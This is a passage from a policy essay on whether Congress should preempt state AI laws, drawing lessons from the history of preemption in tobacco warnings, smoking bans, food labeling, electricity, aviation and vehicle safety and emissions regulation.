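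Opponents of preemption argue that it would freeze regulation before anyone knows the best way to regulate AI. They say that states try different approaches, Congress copies the good ones, and Congress would seldom tighten the rules without the states. Alvarez contrasts Utah, which lets companies test products under relaxed rules, with California and Colorado, which have more demanding laws. She adds that AI changes too quickly for a long pause in state lawmaking. If Congress had passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2015, the ban would have begun before researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

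Recent events give the claim some support. States adopted all three frontier laws after the Senate rejected the moratorium in July 2025. By June 2026, supporters were presenting the Obernolte–Trahan draft as a federal version of all three, according to Demand Progress. Congress might have thought of audits without Illinois's example, but under the moratorium it would have had no state audit law to copy.

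These laws barely count as experiments, though. Developers sell the same models everywhere, so nobody can compare the safety of AI in Illinois with its safety in Ohio. Congressional drafters could borrow the states' wording, but they had almost no evidence about whether it worked.

States can influence Congress even without producing that kind of evidence. Powell argues that members of Congress learn what their constituents want from their state's laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee withdrew her support for a compromise on the moratorium partly out of concern for Tennessee's existing legal protections for artists' voices and likenesses. Preemption would remove much of this pressure on Congress, along with the states' experiments.

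Congress could try to prevent a freeze by giving a federal agency power to update the rules, or by setting an end date for preemption. The June draft did both. It would have preempted state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported, and given rulemaking power to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The groups that signed the letter against the draft liked the rulemaking power but wanted it without preemption, according to the copy posted by Check My Ads, an advertising watchdog. Neither measure would help if Congress extended the preemption and the agency didn't use its power. The six-year record from mortgage lending is too short to show how often that happens, but Congress has barred states from writing their own cigarette warnings since the 1960s.

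## The case for overriding state laws only where a federal rule replaces them

Some people would let Congress override state AI laws only if a federal rule replaces them. Fu and Phillips-Robins came to this view by studying earlier technologies. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, develops it in *AI Federalism* (2025), arguing that Congress should first decide how it wants to regulate AI, then preempt only state laws on the same subject, and adjust the scope of preemption as the technology changes. A federal law protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, for example, could displace state whistleblower laws for those companies but should leave state rules on driverless cars alone.

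The moratorium that the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 did not meet this condition, because it would have blocked nearly all state laws aimed specifically at AI without replacing them with federal rules. Bullock accepts that Congress may decide nobody should regulate a subject, as long as it does so deliberately and the subject is narrow and well understood. But most of the moratorium's supporters had not decided that nobody should regulate AI, and said that a federal framework would come later.

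### Three reasons Congress has preempted state laws

Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress has usually overridden state laws on new technologies because conflicting state laws were breaking up a national industry, one state was about to impose its rules on everyone else, or the subject needed expertise that the federal government was best placed to provide. Nuclear power is one such subject. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial plant, which most state agencies could not do.

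Each of these reasons supports only limited preemption. A conflict between state laws is a reason to override only the laws that conflict, and federal expertise is a reason for the federal government to take over only the questions that need it. Fu and Phillips-Robins add that a rule found in only one state should be overridden only if it is a bad rule and companies are likely to follow it nationwide.

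They also warn supporters of preemption that a single federal regulator can become a bottleneck. Critics accuse both the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of slowing innovation far more than safety requires.

### What Congress put in place of state rules

Before 1978, a federal board controlled fares and routes for flights between states, while states such as California and Texas regulated airlines that flew only within their borders. Those airlines often charged much less, which helped persuade Congress that federal control was keeping fares high. The Airline Deregulation Act removed most federal control over fares and routes and barred states from regulating "rates, routes, or services." The Act weakened economic regulation at both levels, as Congress intended, but federal safety regulation continued.

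Bullock emphasizes how much state aviation law survived, including rules on lost luggage, airport zoning and pilot licensing. But the clause also blocked some uses of state law that didn't set fares or routes. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that it stopped states from using their consumer protection laws against deceptive fare advertising.

Nutrition labeling rules became stricter when Congress preempted state laws in 1990. In the late 1980s, many states were considering labeling bills, and food manufacturers asked Congress to preempt them. State leaders feared weak federal rules, and the George H. W. Bush administration at first doubted that preemption was necessary. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the administration accepted preemption after legislators wrote tough rules that states could enforce but not change. Labels had been largely voluntary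 until the 1990 act made them mandatory on most packaged food. But federal updates were slow. Trans fat did not become a mandatory part of the label until 2006, and no state could require it sooner.

The 1990 act left restaurant menu labeling to states and cities. New York City made chain restaurants post calorie counts in 2008, other places adopted similar rules, and Congress passed a national menu rule in 2010. This is good evidence for narrow preemption, because Congress copied a local experiment that a broader act would have prevented. However, restaurants did not have to follow the national rule until 2018.

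Vermont's labeling requirement for genetically modified food might soon have spread to other states if Congress had not replaced it with a weaker one. Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would take effect if enough other states joined them, and about half the states had bills or ballot measures pending. The labels themselves also faced a reasonable objection, since a broad expert consensus held that the food posed no additional risk and many people thought prominent labels would confuse shoppers. Congress barred state labeling requirements in July 2016, but food companies did not have to comply with the federal replacement until January 2022, so no mandatory labeling rule was in effect anywhere in the country for more than five years.

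With electricity, by contrast, the courts displaced state regulation before Congress acted. Cities regulated the first electric companies, and states began taking over in 1907. As companies started selling power over longer distances, the Supreme Court ruled in 1927 that neither Rhode Island nor Massachusetts could set the price of power sold from one to the other. Nobody regulated such sales until the Federal Power Act of 1935 gave a federal agency authority over interstate transmission and wholesale prices. States kept control of retail sales and still license electricians. The federal act therefore made regulation stricter than it had been after the 1927 ruling.

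These cases support the claim that Congress usually replaces the state rules it removes, but the replacement may be weak. Two of the four federal laws were stricter than what came before, one was weaker than the state rule it displaced, and one was deliberate deregulation. After the 2004 bank rule exempted national banks from state mortgage laws, their lending standards fell even though they still had a federal supervisor.

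### Dean Ball's three-year proposal

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, has written a bill that trades temporary preemption for permanent federal disclosure duties. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) would require developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years to publish a safety framework. Developers with at least 25 million monthly users would generally have to publish a "model spec," a document describing how they intend their models to behave, with an annex on protections for children. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce both duties.

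In return, states could not impose new duties on how developers build, test or release models in the areas of algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. They could still regulate businesses that use AI and apply their general laws to developers. After three years the preemption would end, and the federal duties would become a minimum that states could add to.

The federal duties closely match only one of the four areas, disclosure. For example, the bill would stop states from requiring developers to test their models for racial bias, but it contains no federal testing requirement to replace theirs. Ball answers in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* that people harmed by AI can sue under existing law. He also admits that it is difficult to choose which state laws to block before the country has settled on a national policy.

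Bullock thinks Ball's bill strikes roughly the right balance, although he finds its mental health category much too broad. That judgment is generous by his own standard, which is that Congress should block state rules without replacing them only after deciding against regulation. Ball's bill would instead postpone decisions about pricing and discrimination. It would also block state disclosure laws immediately but give developers 180 days to publish their first federal safety frameworks.

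Supporters of narrow preemption also disagree about what counts as narrow. The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, would gladly replace the three state frontier laws with federal versions. But he expects courts to apply the draft's clause to any law that companies could realistically obey only by changing how they train a model, which might include child safety rules for chatbots.

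A reply in *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, from the newsletter Out of Control, calls the clause "extremely narrow" because most state laws regulate finished products. A chatbot company can usually protect children with filters, parental controls and human review, without retraining the model. This is a good answer for most chatbot laws. But the reply accepts that the clause would probably cover parts of a California law on documenting training data, so even on the narrow reading it covers more than the three frontier laws. Congress could avoid much of this dispute by listing the state laws it wants to override.

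### What has changed since September 2025

When Fu and Phillips-Robins published their review in September 2025, only Colorado had passed a comprehensive law that placed significant duties on AI developers, and three states were considering narrower bills on the most advanced models. They concluded that the feared chaos of conflicting state rules had not occurred and that universal preemption was probably unnecessary for now.

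That description of state law is out of date. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their frontier laws, and Colorado has replaced its act with a narrower one. States passed almost 150 AI laws in 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Fu and Phillips-Robins cited 107 for 2024, but the two counts may not cover the same kinds of law.

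So far, the frontier laws have become more alike. New York's original act differed markedly from California's, but an amendment introduced in January 2026 and signed in March brought the two into line, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares frontier rules through June 2026, reports that the most burdensome state proposals failed while more modest ones, closer to what companies already did, became law. California and New York considered mandatory outside evaluations and dropped them before Illinois adopted its audit requirement.

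The free-market R Street Institute has a less favorable view of state AI laws more broadly. Its *AI Policy Contagion* describes several separate patchworks of state law, on subjects such as algorithmic pricing. It also describes a California rule on labeling AI-generated content that spread to New York, Florida and Virginia even though Governor Newsom had asked legislators to fix it before it took effect. If that account is right, states sometimes copy one another's mistakes. That is a reason for Congress to act on content labels, but it has little bearing on the frontier laws.

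Of Carnegie's three reasons for preemption, federal expertise has gained the most force since 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, and the White House began to take the security risks of frontier models more seriously. The argument about an outlier state is weaker. Illinois is alone in requiring audits, and developers may well follow its law nationwide, but the Obernolte–Trahan draft also included audits, so it is hard to call them a bad idea. Bullock worries that the Illinois audits could become a formality, because developers choose and pay their auditors and the law sets only vague standards. He would have a federal agency license the auditors and write detailed rules for them.

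### Whether Congress can revise its rules

Adjusting the boundary between state and federal power requires Congress to pass laws, and it has struggled to pass any on AI. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Capitol News Illinois reported that Governor Pritzker gave congressional inaction as a reason for signing the Illinois law. Bullock himself thought in November 2025 that the most likely outcome was no deal, because Republicans would need seven Democratic votes to overcome a Senate filibuster.

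If Congress preempts only what it has regulated, states can still respond to everything else. This matters if Congress rarely acts, because it would also rarely correct its mistakes, and a broad statute would contain more of them. Someone who favors broad preemption could argue instead that Congress may get only one chance and should settle as much as possible. Bullock concedes that narrow, repeated preemption may be harder now than it was in the twentieth century, and that early state rules can lock a technology into a bad path.

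An expiry date offers some protection, because states would regain their power unless Congress acted to prevent it. But in 1998 Congress barred states from taxing internet access for three years, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. Bullock cites that law as an example of sensible deregulation, and perhaps it was, but it also shows that temporary preemption can become permanent.

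If Congress must pass a federal rule before it can preempt state laws, gridlock also leaves every state law in place. For now, this gives opponents of preemption what they want. The leading federal bills have moved in their direction too, by leaving stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift.

### Whether AI moves too fast

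About fifty years passed between the first electric lighting in American homes and the Federal Power Act, but AI developers and regulators will not have that long. Bullock thinks this calls for shorter preemption. He suggests two years and thinks even Ball's three may be too long, since OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT three years before he wrote.

The choice of federal rule matters too. John Bailey argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A developer can revise its safety framework when it discovers a new risk, without waiting for legislators. But it can also publish very little. xAI complies with California's law through what Bullock calls a "barebones framework," and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. Bullock wants the Commerce Department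 to have power to set minimum standards, which it could update more easily than Congress could amend a statute.

The White House has moved faster than Congress or the states. On June 12, 2026, the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. Hashim and colleagues reported that by early December, a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Illinois will not require audits until a year later. Bullock warns that without legislation, security agencies will keep making such decisions case by case, on doubtful legal authority and with little protection for the companies affected.

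A short preemption creates a timing problem that Bullock does not address. Federal agencies need time to write rules, and labels for genetically modified food took more than five years to become mandatory. With a two-year preemption, states might get their power back before the federal rule took effect. Congress could solve this by delaying preemption until the federal rule is in force, as it did for the nutrition panel in the 1990 act.

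## Tobacco and whether standards keep moving once states are blocked

Congress has controlled the health warnings on cigarette packs since 1965 and has never let states add to them. The warnings are therefore a decades-long test of whether a federal rule keeps getting stricter after states lose the power to exceed it. Congress left states free to tax cigarettes, restrict smoking indoors and regulate sales, so the warnings can be compared with policies that states could tighten themselves.

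### The 1965 and 1969 Acts

In 1964, a committee convened by the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief public health officer, concluded that smoking was hazardous enough to warrant "appropriate remedial action." The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then adopted a rule that would have required companies, from January 1965, to disclose on every pack and in every advertisement that smoking "is dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases." Several states also moved to regulate cigarette labels and advertising, and New York passed a law in 1965, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992).

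The FTC held off for six months at Congress's request. In July 1965, Congress passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act, which required a milder warning on each pack: "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health." No state or federal agency could require any other health statement on a pack, or any health statement at all in an advertisement. The Act's stated aims were to inform the public and spare the economy "diverse, nonuniform, and confusing" rules.

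Most smokers had never seen a warning on a pack, so the new label was an improvement for them. But it was weaker than the FTC's rule, which would have covered the whole country if it had survived a court challenge. The 1965 Act blocked that stricter federal rule as well as state ones.

The bar on requiring warnings in advertisements was due to expire on July 1, 1969. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, the FTC again proposed such a warning that May. The Federal Communications Commission was considering a ban on cigarette commercials on radio and television, and the California Senate voted to ban cigarette advertising in print as well as on the air.

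Congress responded with the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969, which became law in April 1970. It changed the wording of the warning label from "may be hazardous" to "is dangerous" and banned broadcast cigarette commercials. It also broadened the preemption clause, so that states could impose no "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on how companies advertised or promoted properly labeled cigarettes. This clause applied only to the states and had no expiry date. The FTC had to wait until July 1971 to act, and in 1972 it extended the warning to print advertisements.

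The expiry date seems to have helped by giving regulators and California a reason to prepare stricter rules, and Congress tightened its own rule less than five years after the first Act. But Congress also made the preemption of state advertising rules broader and permanent at the same time. The three-year preemption in the Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 could have led to stricter rules, broader and permanent preemption, or both.

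Congress next changed the label 14 years later, in 1984, when it replaced the single warning with four that rotate from pack to pack. They name lung cancer, heart disease, emphysema, harm to unborn babies and carbon monoxide, and they are still the required warnings in December 2026.

### The picture warnings

In 2009, Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which gave the FDA authority over tobacco. The agency had tried to regulate tobacco in 1996, but the Supreme Court struck down its rule in 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation*. The Act listed nine new warnings, including "Cigarettes are addictive" and "Smoking can kill you," and required the FDA to add color pictures. The words and pictures together would fill the top half of the front and back of each pack and a fifth of each advertisement.

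The Act also gave states a little more power. Under the U.S. Code, they may now restrict the "time, place, and manner, but not content" of cigarette advertising. A state can try to keep advertisements away from schools, but it still cannot require its own health warning.

The FDA issued its first set of picture warnings in 2011. A federal appeals court struck them down in 2012 on free speech grounds because the agency had not shown that they would reduce smoking. The FDA did not propose a replacement until August 2019, after a federal judge ruled that it was taking unreasonably long. The final rule, issued in March 2020, required 11 warnings, nine of which the FDA had written itself. The agency now defended them as improving public understanding, whether or not people smoked less.

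Tobacco companies challenged that rule too, and a Texas judge blocked it on free speech grounds in 2022. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 2024, finding the warnings "factual and uncontroversial," according to Tobacco Control Laws' *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. U.S. Food & Drug Administration*. The companies then argued that the FDA had exceeded its powers. In August 2026, the Fifth Circuit's *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company versus Food & Drug Administration* (2026) kept the rule on hold, holding that the companies would probably win because Congress had listed nine warnings and the FDA required 11. A Georgia judge had also thrown out the rule in 2025 because the FDA withheld important data during the public comment period, and the government's appeal is pending.

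Seventeen years after the Act, cigarette packs do not have to carry a picture. The nine written warnings are not required either, because Congress tied their start date to the picture rule.

| Became law | Warning on cigarette packs | Years since the previous change |
|---|---|---|
| July 1965 | Smoking "may be hazardous" | — |
| April 1970 | Smoking "is dangerous" | 5 |
| October 1984 | Four rotating warnings that name specific harms | 14 |
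| June 2009 | Nine warnings with pictures | Not in force; 42 years since 1984 |

### Whether free speech rulings caused the delay

Someone could object that judges held the labels back and preemption had little to do with it. A state that required pictures would have faced the same First Amendment limits as the FDA. *Lorillard v. Reilly* (2001) supports this objection. Massachusetts had banned outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds. The Supreme Court struck down the ban for cigarettes because of the 1969 preemption clause, and the same ban for cigars and smokeless tobacco on free speech grounds. The cigarette ban would probably have failed even if Congress had never preempted it.

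The timing fits the objection less well. For 25 of the 42 years since 1984, no picture rule existed for a court to strike down. During that time, states could not change the label, the FDA had no authority over it, and Congress did not change it. After the 2012 ruling, the FDA took seven years to propose new pictures. The two orders now blocking the rule concern the FDA's powers and procedures, and the Fifth Circuit has rejected the free speech argument.

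Free speech law also gives governments more room to require short factual warnings than to require disturbing pictures. The Surgeon General concluded in 1988 that nicotine is addictive, yet none of the four warnings from 1984 mentions addiction. If federal law had allowed state warnings on packs, a state could have required a sentence about addiction with little constitutional risk. In 2009, New York City ordered shops to display pictures of diseased organs wherever they sold cigarettes. A federal appeals court struck down the order in 2012 because the 1969 clause preempted it, and did not decide whether the order violated free speech.

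Free speech rulings therefore explain part of the delay since 2011, but not the 25 years before the 2009 Act. In those years, Congress could still act, but preemption prevented anyone else from acting when it did not. It is unknown whether any state would have acted if allowed.

### *Cipollone* and damages as a state "requirement"

Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942, sued three cigarette makers in 1983 and died of lung cancer the next year. A jury awarded her husband $400,000 because one of the companies, Liggett, had broken promises about the safety of its cigarettes. The jury awarded her estate nothing because it held her 80 percent responsible for her injuries. The companies argued that the labeling Acts protected them from liability for anything they did after 1965.

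The U.S. Supreme Court read the 1965 Act more narrowly than the 1969 Act. The 1965 Act barred states from requiring a "statement," which meant a particular warning ordered by a legislature or agency. That Act did not block lawsuits, because a jury that awards damages does not dictate the words on a pack. The 1969 Act barred any "requirement or prohibition" under state law, which is much broader.

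A damages award can count as a requirement because, to win a failure-to-warn claim, a smoker must show that the company had a legal duty to give a better warning. That duty comes from state law, even if judges rather than a legislature created it. The Court also quoted an earlier decision that called the obligation to pay compensation "a potent method of governing conduct and controlling policy."

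Six of the nine justices accepted this reasoning. Two of them would have held that the 1969 Act blocked all of the Cipollone family's claims. The other four, whose view decided the outcome, considered each claim separately, asking whether it depended on a duty about smoking and health in advertising or promotion.

| Claim | Result under the 1969 Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements after 1969 should have carried more or clearer warnings | Blocked | This would be a state requirement about advertising |
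| Advertisements played down the federal warning | Blocked | This would be a state prohibition about advertising |
| The company broke an express promise about its product | Survived | The company chose to make the promise |
| The company lied about or hid important facts | Survived | The duty not to deceive applies to every business |
| Companies conspired to mislead the public | Survived | The duty not to conspire to commit fraud is not specific to smoking |

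Claims about how companies tested and researched cigarettes also survived if they did not depend on advertising or promotion. The companies conceded that the clause did not generally block claims that they should have used a safer design.

After *Cipollone*, smokers could no longer sue for stronger warnings in advertising, but they could still sue companies for lying. In *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that smokers could bring fraud claims under state law. The Court has also had to decide what "requirement" means in laws on other products, including pesticides.

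Congress can avoid this uncertainty by stating in the statute whether lawsuits can still proceed. Its 1986 law on smokeless tobacco barred states from requiring their own warnings and expressly preserved damages claims. An AI statute that barred state "requirements" without such a clause could block some negligence suits as well as the California, New York and Illinois laws.

### What states did with the powers they kept

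The kinds of claims that survived mattered most when the states themselves sued. Mississippi sued first, in 1994, to recover the cost of treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Other states followed, many accusing the tobacco companies of fraud and conspiracy. In November 1998, the four largest cigarette makers settled with 46 states. The other four states, Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota, had already settled.

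The companies agreed to pay the 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. They also gave up billboards, advertisements on buses and trains, cartoon characters and branded merchandise, and released millions of internal documents. The settlement did not change the warning on the pack. The 1969 clause would have stopped a state from imposing many of the advertising limits by statute, but it did not stop companies from agreeing to them in a contract to settle the states' lawsuits.

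Smoke-free laws also spread through state and local governments. Minnesota required nonsmoking sections in public places and workplaces in 1975, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Ending the Tobacco Problem* (2007), and by 2001 more than 3,000 municipalities restricted smoking in some way. *Workplace Secondhand Tobacco Smoke Exposure Among U.S. Nonsmoking Workers, 2015* reports that the number of states banning smoking in all workplaces, restaurants and bars rose from zero in 2000 to 27 by 2015. These laws probably saved lives. AJMC (2026), a health care journal, describes a study that estimated 12 fewer deaths from cardiovascular disease per 100,000 people each year in counties with the laws than in counties without them.

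States and cities also raised the legal age for buying tobacco before Congress did. Needham, Massachusetts, raised it to 21 in 2005. By July 2019, 18 states and more than 450 localities had done the same, according to *Do Tobacco-21 Laws Decrease Smoking in Young Adults?* (Friedman 2019), an interview with a Yale health policy researcher. Her study found that smoking among 18- to 20-year-olds fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about a tenth, in metropolitan areas with a local age-21 law, relative to areas without one. Smoking did not fall in the same way among 23- to 25-year-olds, whom the laws did not affect, according to Evidence for Action's *Banning tobacco sales to people under age 21 reduces smoking*. Congress raised the age to 21 nationwide in December 2019.

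The FDA was slow to act on both labels and menthol cigarettes, but states could step in only on menthol. The 2009 Act banned every other cigarette flavor and left menthol to the agency, which declined to act for over a decade. The FDA proposed a ban in 2022, and the Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025. But Congress had let states regulate sales, so Massachusetts ended the sale of menthol cigarettes in 2020 and California did so in 2022. The O'Neill Institute's *Tobacco Industry Tries, but Fails, to Argue Federal Preemption* (2022) recounts how tobacco companies argued that federal law preempted flavor bans and lost.

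Taxes followed the same pattern. New York raised its cigarette tax to $5.35 a pack in 2023. By then, the federal tax had been $1.01 for 14 years.

Letting states set their own rules had drawbacks too. The first comprehensive statewide smoking ban came more than 25 years after Minnesota's nonsmoking sections, and protection is still uneven. The American Cancer Society's *Advances in Tobacco Control* reports that 62.8 percent of Americans live under comprehensive smoke-free laws. The federal warning is weak, but it reaches every smoker.

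### When states blocked their own cities

Congress never barred states from restricting smoking, but many states barred their cities from doing so. Tobacco companies usually asked for these laws, according to the CDC. Some states blocked local rules and others did not, so researchers could compare the two groups of states.

*The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* (Mowery, Babb and colleagues, 2012) used a large federal survey from 2001–2002, when 18 states blocked at least some local smoking rules. In those states, 69.1 percent of indoor workers had a completely smoke-free workplace, compared with 72.4 percent elsewhere. After adjusting for state smoking laws, taxes, region and other factors, the paper found that this difference was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.06). Smokers' attitudes differed more, with 35.6 percent favoring indoor smoking bans in the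 states with preemption, compared with 44.1 percent elsewhere (P = 0.02).

Mowery and colleagues think that debating and living under local smoking bans changes smokers' minds. But public opinion could also affect whether a state blocks local bans, since a state where people dislike them is more likely to do so. The 18 states that blocked them included tobacco-growing states such as North Carolina, Virginia and Tennessee. The survey covered a single period, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

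The states without preemption also had more local smoking ordinances, an average of 80.8 compared with 34.8, but the numbers varied so much from state to state that the difference was not statistically significant. California had 706, and excluding it lowers the average for states without preemption to about 61.

*State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence because it tracked states over time, covering 18 that blocked local smoke-free workplace laws for some or all of 1999–2021. While preemption was in force, about 0.4 fewer localities per state were active on such laws each year. In Illinois, two localities passed workplace laws during preemption and 27 after the state lifted it. A statewide ban took effect in 2008. In Louisiana, no locality acted until the state repealed preemption, and then 21 did. Eleven of the 18 states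 kept preemption for the whole period.

*An Association Between State Laws Limiting Local Control* (Azagba, Ebling and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger effect. In 2023, the odds that a city had its own complete smoking ban in at least one kind of venue were 93 percent lower in states with preemption. This figure measures little more than whether cities obeyed laws that barred them from acting. It does not show how many people breathed smoke at work, because a statewide ban can protect them without any city law.

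*The impact of clean indoor air exemptions and preemption policies* (Stark, Rohde and colleagues, 2007) came closer to measuring harm. Oregon had blocked new local smoking rules but let cities keep the stricter ones they already had. The researchers tested the urine of 84 nonsmoking bar and restaurant workers for traces of a chemical that causes lung cancer. The 52 who worked where smoking was legal were more likely to have detectable traces than the 32 who worked where it was banned (P = 0.005). The sample was small, but the result is consistent with preemption having left workers exposed to smoking that their cities could otherwise have banned.

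Evidence on smoking itself is more limited. *How State Preemption of Local Smokefree Air Laws Adversely Impacts Quitting* (2016), a fact sheet from ChangeLab Solutions, which opposes such preemption, reports that a complete bar on local laws made young smokers 7 percent less likely to quit, but it does not explain how the researchers reached that figure. As recently as 2021, Penn State's *Assessing the Impact of State Preemption Laws*, a summary of a research project, said rigorous evidence on health outcomes was missing.

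All of these studies concern states overriding cities, so they are only indirect evidence about Congress overriding states. They support the claim that lower governments stop experimenting when they lose authority and often start again when they regain it. JPHMP Direct's *The Consequences of Preemption on Population Health* counts eight states that blocked local rules without writing their own and calls the result a form of deregulation, which is also the main complaint about the 2025 AI moratorium.

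The size of the effects in tobacco does not predict their size in AI. A city's smoking ban protects people in that city, while a state AI law can change a model that people use everywhere, so blocking the state law could reduce safety more. For the same reason, the argument for a single national rule is stronger for AI than for smoking in restaurants.

### Tobacco on the three measures

The strictest state rule before preemption was probably New York's 1965 law, the only state law the Supreme Court cited. The California Senate's 1969 advertising ban went further but never became law. The FTC's rule is a better benchmark than either because it was final and would have applied nationwide.

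Afterwards, most of the country was bound by the 1965 rule, which required a "may be hazardous" label but no warnings in advertisements. The standard that came with preemption was higher than most states had at the time, but lower than the one the FTC was about to impose.

Congress next tightened the cigarette label in 1970, just under five years after the 1965 Act. That is only limited evidence against a freeze, because part of the Act's preemption had expired in July 1969 and the FTC and California were preparing stricter rules. After Congress made the preemption of state advertising rules permanent, the label changed only once more, in 1984. Meanwhile, rules on indoor smoking, sales and taxes kept getting stricter, mostly because of states and cities. This contrast suggests that preemption contributed to the freeze on labels, but it cannot prove it, since states may have cared less about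 labels than about smoke in restaurants.

The freeze also did less damage than its length suggests. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42 percent in 1965 to about 12 percent in 2022, even though the warnings had not changed since 1984. States could still tax cigarettes, restrict where people smoked and sue the companies. How much a similar freeze would matter for AI depends on which of those powers Congress left to the states. They would have many other ways to act if a statute displaced only the three frontier laws, but very few if it also blocked damages suits and rules on the use of AI.

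## Vehicles and whether state power pushes national standards up

Since the 1960s, Congress has limited states' power to regulate cars in two different ways. For crash safety, it barred every state from setting its own standards but let injured people keep suing carmakers. For emissions, it barred every state except California. The same companies have built cars under both laws, so this comparison is closer than the one between cigarette labels and smoking bans. If state power pushes national standards up, emission rules should have tightened more steadily than safety rules.

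### How carmakers came to want national rules

California issued the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s to reduce smog over Los Angeles. As Fu and Phillips-Robins recount, carmakers opposed the limits and, after losing, argued that California was a special case that neither Congress nor other states needed to follow. They asked for national standards only after New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own limits.

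Congress authorized federal limits on vehicle emissions in 1965 and preempted state limits in 1967. Legislators at first favored preempting all 50 states, but California's members of Congress negotiated an exemption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025). The exemption covers any state that had adopted exhaust standards before March 30, 1966, and only California had.

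To use the exemption, California must ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to waive the federal ban before it enforces a new emission rule. The EPA must grant the waiver unless California was arbitrary in judging its standards protective enough, does not need them to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions," or set standards that conflict with the federal law's requirements, such as giving carmakers enough time. California has received more than 100 waivers, and the EPA has fully denied only one request, in 2008.

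A 1977 amendment lets other states adopt California's emission standards if they copy them exactly and give carmakers two years' notice. Carmakers therefore never face more than two sets of standards, and Fu and Phillips-Robins think carmakers would not have accepted more.

States had also regulated crash safety first. Wisconsin passed a law in 1961 requiring front seat belts in new cars, other states followed, and by 1964 American carmakers were fitting them as standard equipment. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966. Under the Act, once a federal standard covers an aspect of a car's performance, any state standard for that aspect must be identical. But under the Act's savings clause, meeting a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law," the judge-made law behind most injury suits. States also kept control of drivers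 and roads, a division that the 2017 driverless-car bills would have largely preserved.

### The 28-year delay over airbags

The Department of Transportation first proposed requiring airbags in 1969. In 1972 it ordered that, from August 1975, cars protect front-seat occupants automatically, without their having to buckle up. Carmakers could comply with airbags or self-closing belts. Before that date, they could install an interlock that kept the engine from starting until people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Drivers hated the interlock, and in 1974 Congress banned the department from requiring it and gave itself the power to veto future rules on automatic protection.

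The department suspended its rule in 1976, revived it in 1977 and rescinded it in 1981 under President Reagan. The 1977 version would have covered all new cars by model year 1984, and the department expected it to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. By 1981, however, carmakers planned to comply by installing detachable automatic belts in about 99 percent of cars, and the department doubted that people would keep them attached.

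Insurance companies sued, and in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the department had acted arbitrarily. The Court reasoned that if detachable belts were the problem, the obvious answer was to require airbags, and the department had not explained why it rejected that option. The Court also remarked that carmakers had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag."

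In 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a new rule requiring automatic protection in 10 percent of each carmaker's model year 1987 cars, rising to all cars by model year 1990. But the department would cancel the requirement if states with two-thirds of the US population passed laws by April 1989 making people wear seat belts. Carmakers lobbied for such laws, and many states passed them, but too few of the laws met the federal criteria, so the rule stayed in force. In 1991 Congress required airbags specifically, in all new cars from September 1997 and in light trucks a year later.

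No state could have required airbags during those 28 years, but few probably would have anyway. General Motors offered them as an option in the mid-1970s and sold only about 10,000 cars with them. Early airbags were also dangerous. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which writes the federal safety standards, estimates that airbags saved about 50,000 lives through 2017. It also estimates that they killed more than 290 people, many of them children, in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008. A state that required the airbags of the 1970s might have saved lives sooner but also caused more of these deaths.

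The states' remaining power over drivers probably saved more lives than the airbag rule. In 1984, when about 14 percent of people in cars wore seat belts, New York passed the first law requiring adults to wear them. By 2017, nearly every state had passed such a law, and about 90 percent of people in cars wore belts. The agency estimates that belts saved 14,955 lives that year and airbags 2,790. State laws don't account for all the lives saved by belts, since some people would have buckled up anyway.

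### Why one seat belt and airbag lawsuit failed and another survived

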